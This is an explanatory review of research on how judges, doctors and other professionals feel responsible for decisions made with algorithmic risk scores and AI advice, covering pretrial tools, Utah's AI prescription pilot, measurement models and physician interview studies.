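# How Responsible Professionals Feel for Decisions Made with Algorithmic Recommendations

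## The professional, the algorithm and the final decision

Judges, doctors, child welfare workers, recruiters and loan officers often see an algorithm's output before they make a decision. Some algorithms estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan. Others recommend an action, such as release or rejection. In most of these jobs, the professional still makes and signs the formal decision. They may follow the algorithm or overrule it, and may feel more or less responsible for the outcome. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observed in *Computer Says No* that research on such systems had mostly dealt with the people affected by the decisions, and much less with the people who make them.

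### From an arrest to a signed decision

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the person may leave jail to await trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that judges in over 40 counties can use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that estimates how a defendant is likely to behave if released. In New Orleans, intake specialists complete the assessment after booking and before the first hearing, according to the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024).

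APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the initiative that supports courts using the tool, gives the simple arithmetic in full. The tool assigns points to nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any charge already pending, and six items of criminal history, including missed court dates. Four facts count towards the likelihood of missing a hearing, seven towards a new arrest and five towards an arrest for a violent offence. The tool converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6 and the third to a flag, either present or absent. Albright notes that the designers obtained the weights by regression on 750,000 past cases.

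At this point the judge has a *prediction*, also called a risk score, which is an estimate with no action attached. A score of 4 for missing court does not determine whether the defendant should go home, report weekly or wear a monitor. To turn scores into actions, local officials write a second instrument, a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and pretrial staff agree on the level in each box. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the grid yields one of five risk levels, and a violence flag moves the defendant up a level. Once a level carries release conditions, the judge has a *recommendation*, an output that names an action. A decision that departs from it is an *override*.

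The grid contains choices that more data could not settle. APPR gives the example of a person with a first-degree violent charge and no criminal record. The person's scores are very low, so the grid alone would suggest release with few or no conditions. Many jurisdictions dislike that result and add guidance that moves such defendants to a higher level, which changes the recommendation but not the prediction. Albright makes the general point that one prediction is compatible with many recommendations, because somebody has to judge which action suits which risk.

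The New Orleans bench card leaves the decision to the judge, based on the circumstances of the case, knowledge of the law and judicial discretion. APPR advises courts to limit when they allow exceptions to the grid, since too many would make decisions inconsistent. The judge therefore has full authority, but also a default that colleagues helped to write and would like to see used.

Several other people have shaped the outcome by the time a judge signs a decision. In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) divide the people involved into decision-makers, who use the tool and in theory carry the responsibility, and analysts, who design it. Analysts have to write general rules in advance, and decision-makers meet the exceptions. They argue that this division of work leaves some hard cases in an undefined area that each group believes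 belongs to the other.

### How much the algorithm decides

Albright arranges these systems along a range with four positions.

| Arrangement | What reaches the professional | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | The facts of the case | A judge sets bail after hearing about the arrest and the defendant |
| Prediction only | The facts and an estimate of risk | PSA scores without a grid |
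| Prediction and recommendation | The facts, an estimate and a named action | PSA scores with a grid of release conditions |
| Automatic decision | Nothing before the decision takes effect | Software issues a prescription renewal and doctors later check a sample |

Court tools mostly occupy the two middle positions, prediction and recommendation. So does *clinical decision support*, software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice on diagnosis or treatment. In lending, a model may give the loan officer only a prediction of default, or the lender may add a recommendation to reject. In hiring, a score beside an application is a prediction, while a rule that discards everyone below a cut-off before a recruiter looks is an automatic decision. Welfare agencies vary as well. Albright describes the American system for housing homeless people, in which an assessment helps to rank applicants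 by need and agencies allocate the available places in that order. A caseworker there has less discretion than a bail judge, because the number of places is fixed and the ranking largely determines who gets one.

The professional's position depends at least as much on the institution's rules as on the software. A *mandate* is a rule requiring staff to consult an algorithm, follow it by default or justify overriding it. In 2011, the Kentucky bail reform that Albright studied introduced recommendations together with a duty to consider the risk level, without changing how officials calculated the risk.

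A recent example of a tool moving along the range comes from medicine. Utah allows a chatbot called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), a letter from officials to the state's medical licensing board, describes a plan with three phases. In the first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the officials refused on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that by July the company expected to move to fully automated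 refills soon. In October Utah approved another company's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

The range is incomplete because it covers only the last step of a decision. Bellenguez and colleagues separate three parts: framing the question, generating the options, and choosing among them. Software can generate the options while the professional still formally makes the choice. For example, a doctor who chooses between two treatments listed by the software has not seen what it left off the list.

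### What it means to feel responsible

*Felt responsibility* is how answerable a person says they feel for a decision and its consequences.

*Decision ownership* is the sense that a decision is one's own work and judgement. It is the concept closest to felt responsibility, but it also covers credit. A radiologist who reports a tumour that the software had marked may accept that she must answer for the report and still feel that the find was not really hers. *Liability* is legal exposure to a claim or penalty for harm, whatever the person feels. *Blame* is other people's judgement that someone is at fault. *Causal influence* is the difference that a person's action made to the outcome.

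A professional can help cause a harm and be held accountable for it without feeling responsible. Suppose a physician spends an afternoon approving prescription renewals drafted by an AI, in an arrangement like Utah's first phase. She glances at each one, finds it sensible and signs. One patient has started a second drug that reacts badly with the first, and ends up in hospital. The physician contributed to the harm, since there would have been no prescription without her signature. The family may blame the company, but her own exposure is also fairly clear. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which supports the boards that license American doctors, took the position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm.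 *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus on Doctors*, a notice about the guidance from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says this applies even if the hospital supplied the software. Yet the physician herself may say that the computer decided and she processed the paperwork.

*Automation bias* means accepting automated advice without checking it adequately, so it describes conduct rather than a feeling of responsibility. She could have checked every renewal carefully and still felt that the decisions belonged to the machine, or skimmed them all and felt entirely responsible. *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), organised by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, is also about conduct. It asks for oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic", with records of when clinicians override or reject what the AI produces. Such records would show what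 doctors did, but not how responsible they felt.

One experiment measured felt responsibility separately from related judgements. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online volunteers oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out the unsafe ones until four, two or one remained. Afterwards the volunteers rated their own responsibility, their causal part in the crash and their knowledge of the situation. Those with one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of causality and knowledge also differed between the groups, but the share of responsibility assigned to the developer did not. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's share, with no change reported in the abstract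 but a difference between the one-option and six-option groups reported in the results.

Faas and colleagues arranged the last flight so that every action ended in a crash. Volunteers with six options were no more able to prevent the crash than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. The appearance of a choice seems to have been enough to increase their sense of responsibility. The researchers warn that designers could leave people a pseudo-choice to keep them feeling responsible.

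Few studies directly measure professionals' own sense of responsibility. Many record who people think *should* be responsible, whom they would blame, or whether someone followed the advice. This evidence is useful, but it concerns norms, blame and behaviour, so any conclusion drawn from it about how a professional feels is an inference.

### Professionals and volunteers

Faas and colleagues' volunteers were not drone operators, which is normal in this field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. Those experiments measured behaviour rather than feelings of responsibility, but even behaviour seems to depend on expertise. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) summarises earlier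 research showing that novices often lean heavily on AI advice, while experts tend to dismiss it in favour of their own judgement, which sometimes makes them less accurate.

Besides having expertise, a professional has a licence to lose. State medical boards have power over doctors but not over AI tools, so any discipline falls on the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards expects a doctor who follows an AI's advice to have a rationale for doing so, and warns that following it without one may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm.

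The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) states that judges in England and Wales are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". It covers chatbots and similar general tools, not risk scores. Both documents set out who should be responsible, but they are not evidence of how doctors or judges feel.

Reputation also matters, and some mistakes damage it more than others. In Albright's model of bail, a judge looks wrong in public if someone they release commits a crime, but rarely if they detain someone, because nobody can observe what the detained person would have done. A recommendation may alter these stakes for a professional in ways that a volunteer who crashes a simulated drone has no reason to expect. The professional may expect a *deviation penalty*, meaning harsher consequences if a decision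 turns out badly after an override, or *blame protection*, meaning less blame or liability if the bad decision was the recommended one.

Professionals also see the same kind of case repeatedly. This teaches them about exceptions and borderline cases that nobody can fully write into a tool beforehand, knowledge that Bellenguez and colleagues call practical wisdom, after Aristotle. Repetition can also change how people use the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' sentences moved with the risk scores, but the judges were lenient with young defendants despite high scores and used the scores less over time. A ten-trial experiment could not have detected that decline. The study's findings describe behaviour, and the decline could equally reflect the judges' growing confidence in their own judgement or their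 growing indifference to the tool.

Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff who make decisions with algorithmic support mostly keep the final responsibility but have no say in whether or how their employer uses the system. Managers expect them to decide faster while also checking suggestions from software they may only partly understand.

These pressures may conflict. A licence and a public reputation give a professional reasons to feel more responsible than a laboratory volunteer would, while a compulsory tool and a long queue of cases give reasons to feel less. Laboratory results therefore cannot settle how responsible professionals feel. It also matters how researchers have measured the feeling and what working doctors report, including radiologists whose software may do anything from marking a scan to reading it first. Does overriding the advice feel more responsible than following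 it, and how much of any difference comes from fear of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation? Does agreeing with a recommendation protect anyone from blame? The answers may differ between judges, caseworkers, recruiters and loan officers, who work under different rules. They may also depend on choices the institution can change, including whether the tool is compulsory, when and how the advice appears, and whether anyone tells the professional plainly that the decision is theirs.

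## How felt responsibility is measured

Researchers usually measure felt responsibility by asking people to rate how responsible they feel. A small change in wording can turn a question about that feeling into one about the law, someone else's fault or how much a person used the software.

### Rating a single decision

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, asked 122 people in Germany, 71% of them students, to play a hiring manager. In each of five rounds, they could listen to short recordings by six applicants before picking one. One group saw an automated ranking of the applicants beforehand, another saw it after making a first choice, and a third never saw one. After the first, third and fifth rounds, everyone rated three statements about responsibility, including "I feel responsible for the outcome of this hiring decision," from 1 (strongly disagree)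 to 7 (strongly agree).

The item used by Langer and colleagues is a good one because it names a person, a feeling and a particular decision. They expected people who saw the automated ranking of applicants first to feel less responsible, but the groups hardly differed. After the first round, the averages were 5.54 with the ranking first, 5.71 with the ranking afterwards and 5.68 with no ranking. Langer and colleagues suggest that all the groups may have felt in charge, or that people knew they could not hand responsibility to a machine. The test was also fairly weak, since the averages were already close to the top of the scale and nobody was actually hired. The ranking was always sound, so no participant had to answer for a bad recommendation.

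Some researchers ask people to rate several parties, because a self-rating leaves out everyone else involved. In the survey for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, members of the public read about a driver called Robyn and answered the question "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?" They scored Robyn, the vehicle and its manufacturer separately from 0 to 100. A respondent could give Robyn 90 and the manufacturer 80, which makes sense if two parties can each be largely responsible for the same harm. However, these respondents were judging a stranger, so their scores measure blame. The same question would come closer to measuring felt responsibility if professionals answered it about their own cases.

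Another format forces the shares to add up to 100%. Respondents might, for example, divide 100 points of responsibility for a decision between themselves, their employer and the software's developer. The answers are easy to compare, but a point given to one party has to come from another. A radiologist who accepts full responsibility for a missed tumour, and also thinks the developer is badly at fault, might give herself 60 points and the developer 40, and so appear to feel less responsible than she does. Meier, Wylie and Laham found in one of the three studies in *Who's to Blame?* that people who blamed one party more blamed the other less. So people do sometimes trade blame off this way, but a forced total would produce the same pattern even if they did not.

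### Questionnaires borrowed from research on work

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published the Job Diagnostic Survey, which includes a measure of "experienced responsibility", the degree to which workers feel personally answerable for the results of their work. One item reads "Whether or not this job gets done right is clearly my responsibility." Researchers could use such items to test whether caseworkers feel differently about their jobs a year after an agency introduces an algorithm. The items are less useful for studying a single decision, because a caseworker may feel responsible for her job overall but not for a particular referral where she followed the algorithm's risk score.

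A study that cites the Job Diagnostic Survey may not have measured responsibility, because most users have taken only the 15 items on job characteristics such as autonomy, according to Paul Spector's *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*, a page in an archive of workplace questionnaires. Kiggundu's *Task Interdependence and Job Design* (1983) separated responsibility for one's own work from responsibility for the work of people who depend on it. The survey's original items do not make this distinction, although it applies to jobs such as call screening in child welfare, where the screener decides which cases reach an investigator.

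Psychological ownership scales measure whether something feels like "mine". The best-known one, by Linn Van Dyne and Jon Pierce, includes the item "This is MY organization." To measure ownership of a decision, a researcher would have to replace the organisation with a diagnosis or a criminal sentence. The adapted scale would capture authorship and credit, but it could miss people who disown a decision and still expect to answer for it. Wang, who developed an accountability scale for leaders, defines accountability partly as ownership of good and poor performance, and distinguishes leaders who claim successes and explain away failures from those who do the reverse. This distinction would transfer well to algorithmic advice. A doctor might claim correct diagnoses and blame the software for wrong ones, and a single ownership score would average the two.

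Felt accountability scales measure how much people feel they must answer to others. A typical item is "I am held very accountable for my actions at work." *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, and responsibility as closer to the duty of completing a task, which people can take on themselves. A clinician with a strict manager might therefore score high on accountability while feeling that the software made the decision, and a judge whose rulings nobody reviews might score low but still feel responsible for them. Accountability may also have several parts. *Individual Accountability in Organizations* (2018) reports three separate factors in its scale, so two people with the same total may have answered quite differently.

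Interviews let people explain what they mean by "responsible". A researcher might say, "Think of the last time you and the software disagreed. Whose decision was it in the end?" The answer may reveal a distinction missing from the rating scales, such as feeling responsible for checking the advice but not for the advice itself. But such answers are hard to compare across hospitals or courts, and professionals may choose their words carefully in front of an interviewer.

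### Douer and Meyer's benchmark

None of these instruments shows whether a person's feeling of responsibility matches what they actually contributed. That requires a separate measure of the contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed one based on information theory in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They measured only *causal responsibility*, the share of the outcome that comes from the human, and excluded legal responsibility, moral responsibility and the duties of a role.

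The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A yes/no decision that could equally go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that anybody could predict has an entropy of 0. If X is the person's action and Y is the algorithm's output, the simple form is:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X) is the total uncertainty in the person's action, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once the algorithm's output is known. H(X,Y) is the combined uncertainty in the action and the output. Some of the researchers' later papers misprint the expanded form by subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y), but the 2018 paper prints it correctly.

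A hypothetical caseworker decides whether to investigate reports. She investigates half of them and the tool recommends investigating half, so H(X) is 1 bit. If she agrees with the tool in 95% of cases, whichever answer it gives, the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.07 + 0.22, and her score is 0.29. If she agrees in only 70% of cases, her score is 0.36 + 0.52, or 0.88. The score would be 0 if she always agreed and 1 if she agreed half the time.

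The score is easy to misread because it counts only the part of a caseworker's action that the tool's output could not predict, which Douer and Meyer call the human's *unique* contribution. A caseworker who tossed a coin for every report would get 1, and one who always did the opposite of what the tool recommended would get 0, because the tool's output would still determine her action. A caseworker who investigates each report thoroughly, reaches her own conclusion and agrees with the tool 95% of the time gets the same 0.29 as one who copies it in 95% of cases.

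The model also assumes that the person and the tool behave consistently over many decisions, which is a problem when a complaint or lawsuit concerns only one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) opens with a single event of this kind. The Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. The paper proposes two other measures for single events. The first scores the person's final estimate of the situation on a scale from 0, the estimate she would have reached using only the system's information, to 1, the estimate she would have reached using only her own. The second compares the action she took with the best one available, given what she knew then. Both require an investigator to reconstruct beliefs and values that nobody wrote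 down at the time.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead compares a person's decision policy with an alternative, and applies a discount based on the expected cost of deciding under each. This is closer to how people usually argue about fault, because it depends on what else the person could have done.

### Ratings set against the benchmark

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 90 students in two experiments. The students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting rectangles on a screen that represented factory products. They knew that defective items tended to be taller, and an automated tool showed its verdict on each item as a red or green light. The researchers controlled how well each student could tell good items from defective ones by changing how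 much their heights overlapped. Each student made 100 decisions with each of two tools and then rated statements from 1 to 7.

The table compares the contribution the model predicted for an ideal user, the contribution calculated from what the students did, and the students' own ratings.

| Student's accuracy | Tool's accuracy | Predicted | Measured | Own rating (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
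| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | High | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | High, but set to raise many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The ratings followed the measured contribution closely, with a correlation of 0.94. That figure comes from six group averages, so it does not show that each individual judged well. The biggest departure from the model was in behaviour. Students who were poor at the task intervened far too much when they had a good tool, and in the first experiment they would have done better by always obeying the light.

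Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately. However, they rescaled the averages before comparing them, so the comparison shows that ratings and contributions rose and fell together, but not whether people overestimated or underestimated their contribution. *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* (Li, Cui and Hsieh, 2024) describes a planned driving-simulator experiment on that question. In Douer and Meyer's study, the students' ratings also depended more on how good they thought the tool was than on how much they had actually contributed. If this holds for professionals, a hospital that advertises its software as excellent could lower doctors' sense of contribution without changing their decisions.

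The larger difficulty is that none of the three statements combined in the "subjective responsibility" score mentions responsibility. They said that the student used the tool's indications, relied on them more than on her own ability, and could have done about as well without them. The researchers reversed the first two when scoring. A surgeon could agree that she relied heavily on a scan and still feel entirely responsible for the operation. Only a separate item used the word, "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process", and it is about people in general and reads more like a principle than a feeling. Agreement with it did fall when the tool was better, from 5.9 to 4.3 among the less accurate students in the first experiment. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people notice when a tool contributes more than they do, but it is an inference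 that they then feel less responsible.

People who watch someone make a decision may judge that person's responsibility differently than the person does. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of engineering students, one deciding and the other watching. The deciders' measured contribution was 81% with the poor tool and 49% with the good one, compared with predictions of 69% and 12%. The deciders rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor tool and 2.5 with the good one. The observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so their ratings depended less on the quality of the tool.

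*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel, where an alarm signals to the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alarm is right 99.975% of the time. Obeying a false alarm ruins about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent, while leaving the control room to check a true one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Always obeying the alarm is cheapest, so the operator's responsibility under the model is zero.

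The researchers then told five employees about an operator who obeyed a false alarm and spoiled 2,000 litres, and asked how responsible he was. A control-room operator put the responsibility low, saying that the alarm was reliable and that obeying it was customary. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held him fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal. Only the control-room operator's answer comes close to felt responsibility, since the others express blame. Still, the supervisor rightly noted that in the story he had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called him. The model included only two options, obeying or going to look, so its responsibility value of zero depends on leaving out a quick phone call.

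### Where measurements go wrong

Many surveys presented as evidence about responsibility, including some of European radiologists, ask who is, or should be, legally responsible. A radiologist who answers "the radiologist" may be reporting the law, her hopes for the profession or her own experience.

Hypothetical cases are a further problem. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) had university students read about automation failures and assign responsibility as outsiders. Vignette studies like this are good at isolating a cause because researchers can change one detail and hold everything else constant. But the reader is not treating a patient, has no licence at stake and cannot remember hesitating over the decision. Even a doctor reading about another doctor is predicting how she would feel in that situation, and she may be wrong.

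Real professionals are harder to recruit, and those who reply may be unusual. If a medical society invites 10,000 members to a survey about AI and 3% answer, the researchers have 300 responses and a margin of error that looks acceptable. But that margin is accurate only if the 9,700 who ignored the email feel much the same as those who answered. People with strong opinions about AI are probably more likely to open the email, and collecting another 300 answers in the same way would not correct for that.

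Professionals who do reply know the expected answer. Official guidance tells American doctors and English judges that they remain responsible, so "I feel fully responsible" is the safe answer, particularly if an employer might see it. Respondents can also say it without having to act on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a driving study in which respondents said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car, yet their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

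Students are poor substitutes for professionals, for the same reasons as the volunteers in the drone experiment. Langer and colleagues' participants had mostly experienced hiring as applicants, and an engineering student who misclassifies a rectangle loses at most two points.

Researchers sometimes count how often professionals override recommendations instead of asking them how responsible they feel. The records already exist, and nobody can change their answer to please an interviewer. But a low override rate might mean that the tool is good, that staff are busy, that overriding requires a form, or that staff have stopped caring. The raw rate is misleading even as a measure of contribution. The invented caseworker overrode only 5% of recommendations but scored 0.29.

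### A study that would measure the feeling

Suppose a hospital is about to introduce software that recommends which emergency patients to admit. In a good study, researchers would ask the doctors who make these decisions how responsible they feel for each decision about their own patients. They would ask within minutes of the doctor signing the decision, when she remembers the case and does not yet know the outcome. They would ask again once the outcome was known, because a bad result may change how responsible a doctor feels for a decision she made in good faith.

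The questionnaire would separate things that most studies combine. Doctors would rate four statements: "I feel responsible for this decision", "This decision was my own work", "I could be sued if this goes wrong" and "My colleagues would blame me if this goes wrong." Another question would ask how much the software affected the decision. Doctors would also rate the responsibility of the developer and the hospital separately, and the ratings would not have to add up to a fixed total.

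Doctors would work without the software for a random set of patients, to give a baseline for how responsible they feel. For another random set, they would record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This would separate doctors who already agreed with the software from those who changed their minds because of it. Doctors should not do this for every patient, since committing to an answer first may itself increase their sense of ownership.

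Overrides need special attention because they are rare. If doctors override 5% of recommendations and each rates 20 decisions, the average doctor contributes one override. Researchers would have to ask doctors about every override and only a sample of the agreements, then compare decisions by the same doctor in cases of similar difficulty. Otherwise, an apparent effect of overriding on felt responsibility might only reflect that doctors override in harder cases.

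The hospital should never see individual answers, and the researchers should publish how many doctors declined to take part. Interviews with some of the doctors who gave unusually high or low ratings would help establish what they meant. The study should run for at least several months, since doctors who check every recommendation in the first week may no longer do so later.

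## What physicians say about their responsibility when AI advises them

Research on doctors outside radiology consists mostly of interviews and written cases, and it seldom records how responsible a doctor felt for a decision about her own patient. Doctors in these studies commonly say that AI may advise but that final responsibility stays with the physician.

A doctor who says she is responsible for a decision made with AI advice could mean any of three things. "I am responsible" describes how she regards a decision she has made. "I should be responsible" is an opinion about how medicine ought to work, which she can hold even if she feels that the software made yesterday's diagnosis. "I will be held responsible" is a prediction about courts, medical boards and employers, which she may believe and resent. Only the first describes felt responsibility. To check the prediction, researchers have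 to ask other people, as in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, where German physicians judged a fictional doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice before a patient came to harm.

Physicians in surveys tend to be asked who should be responsible, and their answers are less unanimous than the common position suggests. In 2021 and early 2022, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked 498 physicians in Germany who should be responsible for errors involving AI, allowing them to name several parties. For a wrong diagnosis, 63% named the physician, 57% the manufacturer and 37% the hospital. At least 99 respondents must have named both the physician and the manufacturer, and 186 did not name the physician. For a wrong treatment decision, 66% named the physician, 52% the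 manufacturer and 39% the hospital.

These are opinions about a rule, and because 61% of the respondents were radiologists, they are only a rough guide to what doctors in other specialties think. In the same survey, 83% named liability for errors as a concern, but a doctor could share that concern and still think the manufacturer should pay.

### Reasons for keeping the final decision

In *Many roads lead to Rome* (2022), Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium. The hospital was about to replace its records system with one that included clinical decision support, which few of the physicians had used. The physicians thought aloud while sorting 30 statements about what such software might do, for example when a doctor orders a drug or a scan. They were happy to hand over many tasks, especially paperwork, but many still wanted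 a physician to supervise the software and make every important decision.

Some physicians wanted control. One objected to software that could block an order, saying "I always want to do what I want." Others thought that a physician has to understand what is going on in a case, and one expected doctors to follow the software more readily if it gave them more information. Another reason was professional autonomy, the view that the choice belongs to the physician because making it is part of the profession. These reasons overlap, since a doctor who did not want the system giving orders could have been defending either personal control or the profession.

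The Ghent physicians almost never appealed explicitly to ethical principles such as fairness or patient autonomy. They usually assumed that doctors have a certain role, then judged the software by whether it interfered with that role. Their statements are therefore mostly about what should happen, and are weak evidence of how responsible the physicians would feel after approving the software's choice.

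A family doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* came closer to describing what it is like to decide. The doctor said "I'm still the critical processing node", because the AI's information would be one more input to the doctor's own decision, but added that it might be different for someone cut out of the process. The remark seems to come from 2022 interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors, described in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. Those doctors were responding to example cases and speculating about tools they might use one day.

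The wish for control also affects which software doctors like. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a small pilot study with simulated patients, physicians chose antidepressants using software that predicted benefits and side effects. They found the software most useful when they could decide how much weight to give each prediction, and they revised their treatment choices most often with that version. The physicians rated the software's usefulness, not their own responsibility for the choices.

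Legal reasons were not among the main ones in Ghent, but they appear in newer work. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, quote a German doctor training in general practice who could imagine sharing responsibility with a manufacturer if it vouched for its product's answers with 99% probability and accepted legal responsibility for them. Until then, the trainee considered sharing impossible.

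A different change would address each of these reasons. Making manufacturers liable might satisfy the trainee but would not help the Ghent physician who disliked being blocked. Better explanations might satisfy a doctor who needs to understand the case. If she has to understand a decision for it to be hers, she may feel less responsible when she follows advice she cannot explain, although none of these studies tested that.

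### Trainees who already use chatbots

Dreher and colleagues interviewed doctors with real experience of using AI, whereas the older interviews mostly record what doctors expected to feel about hypothetical software. The 17 participants were general practice trainees in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, interviewed between March and June 2026. All were qualified doctors, and 15 used AI daily or several times a week. They mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service, often on their own devices. They asked for diagnoses they might have missed, checked drug doses or tested conclusions they had already reached. They could ignore the answer, which is harder for a hospital doctor whose employer makes antibiotic advice mandatory.

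Eleven of the 17 trainees said responsibility remains with the doctor and cannot pass to the AI, and fourteen said the decision stays with the doctor. The trainees did not think "the AI said so" could justify a clinical decision. But seven were concerned that AI support could make doctors feel less responsible or treat decisions as not their own.

Dreher and colleagues list which trainees expressed each view. Five said both that responsibility stays with the doctor and that AI might weaken the feeling of it. These views are compatible because the first is a rule of their profession and the second describes how a person might experience a decision made under that rule. Some described the chatbot as an outside perspective that made a decision feel easier while leaving their professional responsibility unchanged. Several thought this mismatch could mislead doctors.

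This is some of the most direct evidence available about felt responsibility outside radiology, but it is limited. Part of it is hypothetical. One trainee said, "It could be that you feel less responsible as a doctor", which is a guess about doctors in general, so it would be wrong to report that seven of 17 trainees felt less responsible. It would also be wrong to count the other ten as feeling fully responsible, because they may have felt less responsible without mentioning it in an open interview. Dreher and colleagues also warn that trainees may have given answers they thought acceptable.

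The trainees' working conditions suggest why the burden might feel lighter. Nine used AI to check an assessment they had already made, sometimes instead of asking the senior doctor who trained them. One explained that a hospital doctor can call a senior physician, whereas a general practitioner is alone. A senior physician who agrees with a plan takes on some of the responsibility for it. Agreement from a chatbot may be similarly reassuring, but neither the patient nor a medical board can hold the chatbot accountable.

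Their accounts also raise a difficulty for doctors who base their responsibility on understanding the case. Nine trainees used their own medical knowledge to judge whether an answer was plausible, and one pointed out that spotting a mistake requires some knowledge. But 11 feared that reliance on AI could weaken independent or critical thinking, and eight expected doctors to lose factual knowledge. Three recalled a case in which an answer risked influencing them strongly. If those fears are right, a doctor could keep saying that she makes the decision while becoming less able to make it without help. Nobody tested the trainees' skills, so the interviews are evidence only that trainees fear such a decline.

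### Responsibility without control

The Ghent physicians gave control as one reason for keeping final responsibility, but doctors in Liège, also in Belgium, described having the responsibility without the control. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians there in late 2025 (five radiologists, four urologists and two radiation oncologists). They asked the physicians to imagine a tool that would help interpret prostate scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. Seven had already used some form of AI in practice, though only three rated their technical knowledge of AI as good or excellent.

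When the interviewer asked who should be responsible for an AI-related error, the physicians consistently answered that responsibility stays with them. They also pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed or how they work, which means they would have to answer for an error they could not prevent at its source.

The only physician quoted on this point is a radiologist, who thought it would be better if developers took the responsibility. If doctors still had to supervise everything and remain responsible, the radiologist said, "then it's not worth the money." Koshmanova and colleagues report that this doctor considered such a transfer unlikely in practice. The radiologist therefore expects to be held responsible, but this sounds more like resignation than a sense of ownership. The urologists and radiation oncologists may have felt the same, but the paper does not quote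 them on it.

One urologist did give a reason that resembles the Ghent physicians' point about understanding. The urologist said that patients differ in age, other illnesses and psychology, and that humans should judge those differences. The urologist also described giving patients the main line of reasoning but leaving out the discussions behind it, which could unsettle them. A doctor who does this with AI advice presents the decision as entirely their own. One patient in the study wanted to be told about the AI in order to know that it had influenced the doctor's opinion.

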